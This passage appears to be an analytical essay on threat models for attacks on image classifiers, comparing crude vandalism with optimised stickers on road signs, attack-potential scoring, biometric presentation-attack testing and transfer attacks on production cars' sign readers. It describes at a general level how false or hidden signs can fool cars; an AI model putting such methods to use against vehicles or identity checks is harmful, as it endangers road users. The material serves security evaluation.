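There is some anecdotal evidence from physical objects. Gilmer and colleagues collected posts from people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The objects included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people presumably had no special training and knew nothing about the model's design. But nothing was at stake, and the posts can't be used to calculate a success rate because people post their successes.

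Deployed cars also make mistakes on their own that an attacker could reproduce without designing anything. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past ramp closures into construction sites. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that in November, American regulators were investigating whether the company's cars still ignored the stop signs on school buses after a 2025 software recall. Neither report shows that a classifier was at fault, since the error could lie in the software that decides what the car does.

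Testing against these simple attacks is useful even to an evaluator who worries mainly about experts. An expert can also draw a random line, so a model that fails against random lines fails against every attacker with the same action space. Gilmer and colleagues therefore treat resistance to simple attackers as a necessary step towards resisting sophisticated ones.

### The sticker, the bag and the knocked-over sign

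Defence papers cite the stop sign perhaps more often than any other scenario. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction could compute a sticker, as Eykholt and colleagues did, but they could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

| | Computed sticker | Bag over the sign | Sign knocked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Computer, a model to attack, photographs, printer | A bag | Little or nothing |
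| Skill needed to devise it | Machine learning | None | None |
| What can make it fail | Distance, angle, light, or a different model in the car | Somebody removes the bag | Somebody puts the sign back |
| What the classifier reports | A wrong sign, sometimes one the attacker chose | No stop sign | No stop sign |
| What human drivers see | Usually still a stop sign | No stop sign | No stop sign |

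The crude methods are clearly better on cost, expertise and reliability. Gilmer and colleagues give knocking down the stop sign a 100% success rate, since no change in light or viewing angle restores the sign. That figure is reasonable for a car that relies only on its cameras. A car with the stop sign on its map might still stop, but the map could also protect it from the sticker.

They add that the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing and misleading signs anyway. Signs blow over, some junctions never get the sign they should have, and shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. A car that handles these cases safely already has some protection against a vandal. Making a classifier resist invisible changes seems unwise if it then misreads ordinary signs more often.

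### Many people, already in front of the camera

Untrained attackers can cause more failures than experts, even with a much lower success rate, if there are enough of them. In an invented example, 10,000 teenagers try to get past an age check with whatever they find at home and 3% succeed, which makes 300 failures. Twenty experts try computed patterns and 90% succeed, which makes 18. The experts would cause as many failures as the teenagers only if there were far more experts or the teenagers almost never succeeded. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, draws the same conclusion from Gilmer and colleagues' paper, arguing that "an army of internet trolls" trying stupid things should be considered before a highly sophisticated adversary.

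Ease of access also supports assuming an untrained attacker. Attacking an online classifier takes an account, a way to send queries and usually some code, but a person in front of a camera needs none of these because whatever they wear or hold up becomes part of the input. The Waymo recall alone covered nearly 4,000 cars that operate on public streets, where any pedestrian can step into view.

Judging a threat by how many people could carry it out makes most sense when each success does a small and similar amount of harm. It works poorly for cars, where one success by one expert could kill somebody. It also assumes that attackers risk little by failing. Goodfellow describes a guard who photographs visitors at the entrance to a secure building. A person who keeps coming back in different glasses is likely to be arrested, so even a modest chance of rejection deters experiments. If the attacker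 can buy a copy of the same system and rehearse at home, the deterrent mostly disappears. A teenager alone with an age check can also retry with little risk, unless the service limits attempts.

### Whether a missing sign counts

A classifier that reports no stop sign when the sign is lying in a ditch or covered by a bag has made no mistake. Gilmer and colleagues also suggest covering the sign with a picture of another sign, but a classifier that reports the sign in the picture is also correct.

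The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues, a knocked-over sign, doesn't fit their own definition of a successful attack, which requires a labelling error. They anticipated this problem, and write that if an attacker has an easier route that involves no labelling error, this suggests that the adversarial example game misses something important about the security of that system. Their reply is convincing for anyone deciding whether a car is safe, and the knocked-over sign belongs in a test of the whole car. It doesn't help someone comparing two classifiers, since both will be correct when they detect no sign. That comparison needs changes that leave the sign readable to a person, such as tape, dirt, scratches or marker pen.

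### What an attacker gains from subtlety

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may last longer before somebody removes it. It is unclear how much longer, since Ji and colleagues say it is a significant challenge to keep an adversarial patch on a sign undetected for long periods, and crude damage can last surprisingly long. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, three 18-year-olds died in February 1996 at a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the stop sign lay out of sight beside the road. The registry lists the three people charged over the sign as exonerated. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that at least 11 trial witnesses had noticed the fallen sign in the preceding 24 hours and hadn't reported it. In CBS News' *A Question Of Roadside Justice*, later witnesses swore that it had been down for days. A county engineer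 estimated that vandals damage, knock down or steal 25% of all the road signs ever put up around Tampa. One junction in the 1990s can't establish how long obvious damage usually lasts, but the assumption that people repair it quickly also needs evidence.

A subtle attack has a clearer advantage when the attacker wants to choose the victim. A missing stop sign endangers every driver, whereas a computed pattern can mislead a machine while people still see the sign. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), the attacker shines an ultraviolet lamp on a traffic sign and can turn it on only at certain hours or when a particular car approaches. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), patterns printed on pedestrians' T-shirts work when the wearers stand together and stop working when they move apart. In several of that paper's tests, the model often reported stop signs in place of pedestrians, yet the car didn't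 stop.

An attacker may also want a specific error, such as making the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A large picture of a speed limit sign causes this error too, but every passing driver can see it. The computed sticker's remaining advantage is again that people don't notice what the classifier detects, which gives someone who wants to harm only automated cars a real reason to prefer it. It is unclear whether such people exist, and Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

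### Small changes as a research problem

Small perturbations are still worth studying. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons besides security: to measure how far machine vision still differs from human vision, and to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while an optimiser that searches for failures may find one. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) similarly argues that engineers may want to know the worst case for a car even if they don't believe that anyone would try to cause a crash. Gilmer, Ford and Carlini (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, present evidence that errors on tiny computed changes and errors on random noise have the same underlying cause, so work on one should help with the other.

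Gilmer and colleagues accept such reasons. They ask researchers either to present this work as basic machine learning or to name a real system and a realistic attacker. Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, also call the small-change threat model "highly limited", but they defend it as a minimum standard. They argue that a model that can't resist small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though one that can may still fail. The digit defence, for example, withstood small changes but failed when the background changed.

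The perturbation budget, ε, is easier to criticise than to replace. A foldl.me review of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues objected that deciding whether a change preserves the content may be as difficult as building the correct classifier. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious formula for this. They suggest listing kinds of change that people agree preserve the content, such as rotations, added lines or altered backgrounds, then keeping some of them out of training and testing on those. This is less tidy than ε, which may partly explain why researchers still use ε. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, another commentary on the paper, suggests that researchers like small-perturbation games because they are fun and can be defined in one short equation.

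The central question of the 2018 paper has held up better than its examples. Raff and colleagues still ask of each published attack whether the attacker would have to pass up an easier way to the same goal. They apply this question to a printed patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition, and observe that anyone nearby who sees such an obvious sticker will know the wearer is hiding something. But they also warn that as a company fixes its ordinary weaknesses, the adversarial attack eventually becomes the easiest option.

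## The case for grading attackers by the effort an attack takes

Once a company has fixed its ordinary weaknesses, an adversarial attack may become the easiest option, so the company needs a way to tell which attack is easiest. Security engineers who certify products have long done this by estimating how much effort each attack takes. They state how much effort a product withstands, rather than assuming a single attacker, expert or untrained.

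Grading attackers by effort closes a gap in the worst-case position, because a limit on effort, unlike a perturbation budget, applies to every kind of change. An evaluator who tests a sign reader up to some level of effort has to look for every attack that takes that much effort or less, including putting tape on the sign, which takes almost none. The higher levels also cover attacks by experts.

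### How attack potential works

The usual measure of effort is attack potential, which comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Under the scheme's manual for evaluators, the *CEM* (2022), the evaluator plays an attacker with Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High attack potential. To test a product at Moderate, the evaluator searches for weaknesses, designs attacks and carries them out. The product fails if any attack requiring less than High potential works. Evaluators don't have to look for harder attacks. If they find one, they report it as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass.

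The level also determines how widely an evaluator must read. The scheme has five evaluation steps, and at the lowest two the evaluator only needs to know what security mailing lists and bulletins have covered. From the third step up, the evaluator also searches conference papers and university theses. Research on optimised stickers appears mostly in such papers, so an evaluator at the lowest two steps could follow every rule and still miss it.

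Five factors determine attack potential: the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the target, their window of opportunity (how easily and for how long they can get at the target) and their equipment. ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, uses the same five. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, reproduce its points:

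| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week 0, a month 1, six months 4, three years 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

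The evaluator adds up the points and converts the total into a rating of attack feasibility. A lower total means higher feasibility because the attack takes less effort. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The evaluator then combines feasibility with the harm the attack would do to get a risk value. One formula in the standard is R = 1 + I × F, where I is impact and F is feasibility.

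### A strip of tape and an optimised sticker

The next table applies these points to a stop sign on a public road. The numbers are illustrative, and another evaluator could defend different ones. The table splits the optimised sticker into three cases because the effort depends heavily on where the attacker gets the gradients.

| | Strip of tape | Sticker computed on the car's own model | Sticker computed on a public substitute | Printed copy of a sticker somebody has posted |
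|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | High | High |

Half of the 22 points in the second column come from getting hold of the car's model: 7 for confidential knowledge and 4 for the tools to extract it. An attacker who can use a substitute model avoids all 11. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) gives a worked example of the same effect, with an attack that threatens a car's lane-keeping and scores 8 points. Removing the need for knowledge cut the score by 13 and raised the feasibility by two ratings, without changing the possible harm. Knowledge alone can account for at most 11 points, so the attack must also have needed less of something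 else.

The tape and the substitute-model sticker get the same rating, although the tape takes minutes and the sticker takes an expert several months. Röttgermann and colleagues point out that the top band is almost twice as wide as the others. A company would have to keep the points as well as the rating to tell an untrained person from an expert with a laptop, which is the distinction that evaluators of vision systems argue about.

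*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes elapsed time as the time needed to find the weakness and to carry out the attack. This leaves it unclear whether the elapsed time for someone who downloads and prints a finished sticker should include the months its designer spent. Smartcard evaluators score the two phases separately, but *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) confirms that ISO/SAE 21434 does not distinguish them. Even the smartcard method adds the two scores together in the end, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), so an attack that was hard to invent but is trivial to copy can still get a high total. For a sign classifier, both scores seem worth reporting.

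These points don't measure how often an attack works. A score of 1 for tape means that the attack takes almost no effort to try, but the evaluator still has to test whether it fools the sign reader.

### Ordering what an attacker knows

The points for knowledge follow a single scale from public to strictly confidential. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) gives a more careful ordering for image classifiers. It treats each kind of information as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers the attacker's questions. Oracle A dominates oracle B, written B ⊏ A, if anyone who has A's answers also has B's or can compute them in a reasonable time.

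An attacker who has the model's weights can run the model and read off its scores, and an attacker who has the scores can pick the highest one to get the label. This gives

labels ⊏ scores ⊏ weights.

Knowing the model's exact architecture likewise dominates knowing a list of architectures it might have. But neither query access to the scores nor knowledge of the architecture dominates the other, because querying the scores doesn't by itself reveal the architecture, and an attacker who knows the architecture still needs the weights to compute the scores. An ordering that ranks some pairs but not others is called a partial order. Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw up similar orders for what the attacker knows about the data, the training procedure and any defence.

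A points scale has to rank every pair of attackers, including pairs with no natural ranking. Suppose one attacker can query a face recogniser but knows nothing else about it, while another has the training photographs but no access to the system. Whether the scale gives them different scores or the same score, the ranking is a convention.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also tested whether the ordering predicts success. They gathered 83 papers, most from 2022 or later, and selected 20 for closer study. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, attackers who had the weights of an undefended model caused errors on about 96% to 100% of images. The best transfer attack reached 93.5%. Its designers had the training data and the training procedure, but knew only which architectures the target might have. The models got about a quarter of images wrong even without an attack, which inflates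 every attack's success rate, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a corrected score, which is the square of the success rate minus the square of the ordinary error rate. The transfer attack scores 0.935² − 0.251² ≈ 0.81. Among attacks that used the weights, those they could score this way reached 0.88 to 0.92.

The scale may therefore award too many points for a secret model, at least if its training data are public. These results come from small changes to image files, though, and the papers used different budgets and sometimes different models. Physical patterns, such as the road-sign rings of Ji and colleagues, have usually lost more of their effectiveness when transferred between models. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also found that studies of transfer attacks assumed the attacker knew the training procedure but didn't list this knowledge in their threat models. An evaluator who copied those threat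 models would underrate the effort an attack takes.

### How laboratories test biometric cameras

Graded testing of cameras is most developed in face recognition. A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric camera with something shown to it, such as a photograph, a mask or a disguise. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to test for such attacks. It distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for somebody else, from concealers, who want it not to recognise them.

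The standard groups attack objects into species. A species is everything made by one recipe, so paper masks of ten different people, all printed and cut in the same way, belong to one. Testers then measure several error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one species that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom the detector flags as attackers.
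- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks with one species that the whole system accepts, after both the detector and the face matching have done their work.

Testers measure attacks species by species because an average can hide a species that always succeeds. ISO gives the example of two systems, each facing ten species 100 times. One stops every attack with nine of the species and none with the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other stops 85% of attacks with each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets in every time. ISO therefore defines an APCER for a given attack potential, the rate for the most successful species that an attacker of that strength could use. By this measure, the first system has an error rate of 100% and the second 15%.

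Testers rate an attack's effort only after the attack has worked. When they have no model of the attacker's skill, ISO considers it valid to assume that the attacker always brings the best possible version of an object, and then to rate the effort and expertise that version required. This approach draws on both of the other positions, because the tester attacks as well as possible and also reports how much effort the attack took. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020), applies Common Criteria evaluation to the detection of presentation attacks.

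The best-known grades come from iBeta, an American testing laboratory. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) confirms the cost limits the industry often cites, which are $30 of materials per species at Level 1 and $300 at Level 2. iBeta's staff described the newer Level 3 to Biometric Update in a sponsored article, *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* (June 2025).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
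|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Layman | More knowledge, access to specialised materials | Significant background knowledge and funding |
| Typical objects | Photographs, paper masks, short videos on a phone or laptop | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation software | Custom-made, hyper-realistic masks, with lighting arranged to suit |
| Material cost per species | Up to $30 | Up to $300 | Limit eased |

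The basic version of Level 1, which tests only whether the software can tell a living person from an object, consists of 900 attacks with six species, and none may succeed. Level 2 consists of 750 attacks with five species, and 1% may succeed. A company must complete Level 1 before attempting Level 2. Yoti, a British identity company, was the first to pass Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*, published in January 2026.

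Vendors often wrongly call these "ISO levels", and iBeta's own document encourages the mistake by attributing two main levels of testing to the standard. The ISO contents list does include a chapter on "levels of evaluation", but those levels are the attack detector, the capture device and the full system. They describe which part of the product the laboratory tests and are unrelated to the attacker's effort. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's guide, calls the confusion the most repeated mistake in the industry and attributes the levels to iBeta's testing programme. iBeta itself acknowledges, a few pages after attributing the levels to the standard, that ISO sets no limits that would amount to certification.

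This matters because another programme can set different pass marks for attacks with similar objects. The FIDO Alliance's certification, as iBeta described it in 2022, used photographs and latex masks much like those in iBeta's Levels 1 and 2. A system met FIDO's Level 1 if no more than 15% of attacks succeeded, and its Level 2 if no more than 7% did. A face scanner that let through one photograph in ten would have met FIDO's Level 1 but failed iBeta's.

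### What current rules ask for

Few legal rules specify which attacker an evaluator should assume. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in more than 55 countries to manage cybersecurity risks, and ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard for doing so. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, criticise it for setting no thresholds for action. Two companies can find the same risk in the same part, and one can fix it while the other accepts it. The standard also allows two ways to rate feasibility other than by effort, and Costantino and colleagues cite a study which found that the three are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. One is based only on how close the attacker has to get, so it may rate putting tape on a sign as less feasible because somebody has to walk up to it.

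Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and it mentions adversarial examples. But the protective measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article specifies no attacker, level of effort or acceptable success rate, so a provider could assume anyone from an unskilled attacker with a pen to an expert with the model's weights.

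The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars remain largely outside Article 15 because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle legislation.

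NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. Evaluators can use it to describe an attacker in terms that others will understand. It doesn't rank attackers by effort or recommend which attacker to assume for a road sign classifier or an age check, and it imposes no duties.

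### Scores are judgements

The obvious objection to attack potential is that its scores look more exact than they are. The sticker computed on the car's own model got 22 points in the table above. An evaluator who believes that a proficient student could make it in a month, with restricted documents and standard equipment, would give it 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8, which is high feasibility. Another who thinks the same sticker takes several experts and strictly confidential files would give it 4 + 8 + 11 + 1 + 4 = 28, which is very low.

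Practitioners report this problem too. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* cites Greiner and colleagues, who found that the scoring method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. For a road sign, it could mean the minute an attacker needs alone with the sign or the few seconds a particular car takes to pass it. The same survey cites Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort. Röttgermann and colleagues, who otherwise support scoring, accept that experts will disagree about the inputs and that no scoring system can remove the uncertainty.

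Attacks with several parts are especially hard to score. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, describes an attack on the protected area of a phone chip that needed four separate flaws. Finding each flaw rated only 6 to 8 points on the smartcard scale, where a product needs to withstand attacks of at least 16 points to earn any rating. Together, the four flaws total 24 to 32 points, which spans ratings from Enhanced-Basic to High. O'Donoghue notes that the smartcard method doesn't really account for such attacks. An attack on a car could also have several parts if it has to fool the classifier, then the tracker that follows the sign from frame to frame, and then the map.

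Defenders of scoring can reply that evaluators would disagree even if nobody wrote down a score. Two evaluators who arrive at 8 and 28 can see that they differ on time, expertise, knowledge and equipment, and can then find out how long a student actually needs. If an evaluator just calls an attack "realistic", a colleague has nothing to check. Apruzzese and colleagues would go further and express effort as cost. I find the defenders' reply a persuasive reason to publish the five scores, but a much weaker reason to trust the total.

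### Ratings age

An attack gets easier when somebody publishes a tool for it, and the product's rating then overstates its security even though the product hasn't changed. Common Criteria acknowledges that easily available information and attack tools can substantially raise an attacker's potential. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in judging how long an attack takes. If an agent wrote and ran the optimisation for a layman within a week, the sticker computed on the car's own model would lose 6 points for expertise and 4 for time. Its total would fall from 22 to 12, raising its feasibility from low to high.

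This affects the worst-case position less, because an attacker who already knows everything gains nothing from a leak. Better algorithms can still expose a worst case that earlier ones missed, as they did with the ICLR defences. The remedy for graded testing is to date every rating and repeat the test. iBeta added Level 3 partly because its staff saw attackers becoming more sophisticated, so a Level 2 pass from 2022 is no longer a pass on the hardest test the laboratory offers.

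### What a pass at a low level covers

A Level 1 pass means that six attack recipes, each costing no more than $30 in materials, failed in one laboratory, but buyers can easily read it as "secure". ISO warns that error rates for one set of attack objects don't carry over to another, and that a different laboratory may not reproduce them. It estimates that current materials allow tens of thousands of kinds of attack object for fingerprints alone. A company may also have failed before it passed, since iBeta permits a limited number of retries.

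The ISO standard covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes the security of the system as a whole, so no level of the test covers an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video directly into the software.

The gap is even wider for age checks. ISO's definition of an attack is broad enough to include a person who has altered their own features, but iBeta's basic test checks only whether a living person or an object is in front of the camera. Software can correctly accept a teenager with a pencilled moustache as a living person and still get their age wrong. A perfect result on the test doesn't show how often that happens.

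## Whether optimised stickers fool the sign readers in cars on sale

Most published success rates for optimised stickers were measured on models that researchers trained themselves or downloaded. Carmakers keep the weights of their sign readers secret, so an outsider who wants to use gradients to design a sticker that fools a car needs a transfer attack.

Wang and colleagues presented the first large-scale test of this kind at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four car models on sale, with stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They took attacks from earlier papers, recomputed them on substitute vision models and tried them on the cars without any knowledge of their software. Of 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

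The 6.67% is two successes out of 30, and it describes none of the cars well. One sign-reading function failed every time on some of the cars, and no attack succeeded in the other combinations. ISO's reason for testing masks and photographs species by species also applies here. Someone who owns a car with the weak function is no safer because other cars did well.

Part of the fall from 51.6% probably has little to do with cars and comes from the usual drop in success when an attack computed on one model is used against another. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, an older attack called SIB fooled the detector used to compute it in 98.6% of digital test images, but succeeded less than 5% of the time on most of the other detectors tested.

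### A detected sign stays in memory

Wang and colleagues think a common design feature, which they call spatial memorization, may be another major cause. Once the car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. A sticker that hides a stop sign in nearly every video frame can therefore still fail, because the car may need to detect the sign only once.

Suppose the car gets 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time. If the chances are independent, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

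Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Suppose the car has a probability of only 0.1 of misreading a poster as a speed limit sign at each of 20 moments. The attack fails only if the car never misreads the poster, which again has a probability of 0.9²⁰, so it succeeds in about 88% of approaches.

For n independent moments, with a chance p of hiding a real sign and a chance q of producing a false one at each moment, the success rates are

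hiding: pⁿ
false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With n = 20, a sticker has to work at 96.6% of moments to hide a sign in half of all approaches, but at only 3.4% of moments to produce a false sign in half of them. To make the car read a stop sign as a speed limit, the sticker has to suppress the stop sign throughout the approach and produce the speed limit at least once.

The assumption of independence is clearly wrong for video, because consecutive frames look much alike. If each attack worked either at all 20 moments or at none, the hiding sticker would work in 90% of approaches and the false sign in 10%, the same as their rates at a single moment. The real rates presumably lie between these and the rates calculated assuming independence.

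An average success rate also conceals differences between moments in the car's approach. A sticker that always hides a sign at 19 distances but never at the twentieth has an average success rate of 95%, yet the car detects the sign on every approach. A false sign needs only one distance at which it always works.

### Scoring the whole approach

Wang and colleagues designed new measures of attack success that account for the effect of memory and score the car's whole approach to a sign instead of separate frames. They applied these measures to existing attacks and made seven observations, some of which contradict earlier papers. Their measures imply that hiding a sign is at least as hard as creating a false one. If both attacks have the same chance p of success at each of n moments, hiding succeeds overall with probability pⁿ, which can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of creating a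 false sign.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) had reached the opposite ranking by counting frames. It found that hiding attacks were more robust and transferred better between models. Its explanation was that hiding a sign only requires removing the features that a detector uses, whereas a false sign has to imitate them.

The table gives that study's per-frame success rates. The last two columns are illustrative calculations that apply the arithmetic above to 20 independent moments. The attackers computed all the patterns on YOLOv5, and the YOLOv5 row comes from a driving test at 20 to 30 km/h.

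| Detector | Real sign hidden, per frame | False sign detected, per frame | Real sign hidden for the whole approach | False sign detected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.5% | 60.5% | 49% | over 99.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.0% | 54.7% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| SSD | 95.4% | 28.2% | 39% | 99.9% |
| CenterNet | 97.6% | 19.7% | 62% | 98.7% |
| RetinaNet | 71.0% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 92% |

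The ranking reverses for every detector. The study said its false signs almost failed against RetinaNet, but a car that remembers the signs it detects might still detect one in most approaches.

The column for hidden signs probably understates how well the attack works. The study counted a frame as a success only if the detector would have found the unaltered sign in it. Beyond 25 metres the camera's resolution was often too low for that, so those frames counted as failures even though the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Distance also affected the false signs, which worked well at 10 to 15 metres by day and almost never beyond 25. If the car remembers signs it has detected, the short range doesn't matter much to an attacker who only wants the wrong symbol on the dashboard.

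Newer papers often still report results per photograph. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and a new training method raised this to 12. The result is useful for comparing training methods, but a car at 35 mph covers the last 4.58 metres in about 0.3 seconds, and by then it has normally had many chances to read the sign and store it.

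### Earlier demonstrations on single cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* what they believed was the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. The team, from the car electronics supplier Harman, attacked speed limit signs because most commercial readers then recognised only those. They trained their own classifiers on photographs of German signs and computed patterns in shades of grey that a passer-by might mistake for wear or sun damage.

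The team expected fewer than 5% of such signs to fool the car, so they screened candidates before printing any. They showed about 1,500 on a television screen, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier that they hadn't used to compute the patterns. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. They then chose by hand which of these to print at full size.

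They then drove a car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those did so on almost every lap.

This 40% is hard to compare with the 6.67% from 2025 because it comes from one car and is a share of signs that had already survived two rounds of selection. The two tests also define success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car didn't react to the altered sign, since ignoring such a sign is a reasonable way to handle it. An attacker who wants to hide a speed limit would count that as a success. The researchers did count it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute, which was unexpected and which they couldn't explain.

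The consistency from lap to lap seems more worrying than the 40%, because an attacker with a car of the same model could print several signs, drive past them and keep one that works. If each sign independently has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The attackers in the 2025 test could not discard their failures in this way.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* also tested a new car, whose brand it didn't name. The car normally displayed a 40 km/h limit after passing the sign, but it didn't display 40 when the sign carried a pattern meant to hide it or to cause any misreading. The paper claimed no success on this car with false signs or with patterns meant to make it read one chosen limit as another. When Wang and colleagues later reproduced the attack, it had no effect on their four cars. The results don't conflict, since the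 cars were different, but they show that success on one car proves little about others.

### False signs on production cars

If the memory explanation is right, false signs should fool real cars more often than their success rates on models would lead us to expect. Two tests support this, though neither proves it.

In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023), a Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of the printed attack pictures as stop signs. A text-to-image model generated the pictures from written descriptions alone, without optimising them against a sign reader. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could therefore carry out the attack, and might even have come up with it.

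However, pictures made this way often keep recognisable parts of a stop sign, including the word "STOP". In a later survey of 121 people, 68% saw a real stop sign in pictures that contained the word, compared with 26% for pictures without it. A car that detects a stop sign in a picture containing the word gives the same answer as most people, so the 73% may overstate how often the car made a mistake.

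The survey comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, published in November 2025. Its attack, DiffSign, also starts from a text-to-image model but uses gradients to optimise the picture until a substitute detector identifies it as the chosen sign. In digital tests, leaving out this step cut the success rate from more than 80% to less than 1%.

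The researchers then tried DiffSign on cars from two leading brands. They tried to make one car display a 5 km/h limit and another a "Children Crossing" sign, with the picture straight ahead or off to the side. They drove past ten times in each scenario while somebody in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. Between runs they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a single detection could not count again on the next run.

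DiffSign did better on the cars than in digital tests on eight models, where its average success rate was 82.7%. Memory would explain this, since each approach gives the car many chances to make one mistake. But the car test took place on a single sunny afternoon, so chance or favourable conditions could also explain the difference. The test did not compare DiffSign with other attacks on the same cars.

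A false symbol on the dashboard also doesn't mean that the car will make an emergency stop. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. One of the older attacks worked only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the driving decision, whereas a detector recognised DiffSign from as far as 30 metres. One detection may be enough to put a false sign into memory, but it has to come early enough to make the car brake. The tests on the two production cars showed only what appeared on their displays.

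### What the results mean for the choice of attacker

Evaluators who assume an expert can point to the function that failed every time, because the attackers broke it without seeing the car's weights. They can also fairly object that the 28 failures came from attackers who hadn't adapted to the car. The usual optimisation maximises average success over many simulated views. An attacker who knows about the memory would maximise the lowest success rate at any distance:

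maximise minₜ P(sign hidden | t),

where t runs over the distances and angles of a whole approach. This is a harder problem, and a small sticker may not be able to solve it. But the failure of attacks designed for a different goal can't show that it has no solution.

The same results are a good reason to start with simpler attackers. The 28 failed combinations used methods that take machine-learning skills to reproduce. The car's memory doesn't protect against a bag over the sign, because the car then has nothing to detect at any of the 20 moments. The pictures that fooled the Tesla are more interesting because they cause a labelling error without any gradients. Still, the four-car test covered only computed attacks, so it can't show that tape on a speed-limit sign would have worked better.

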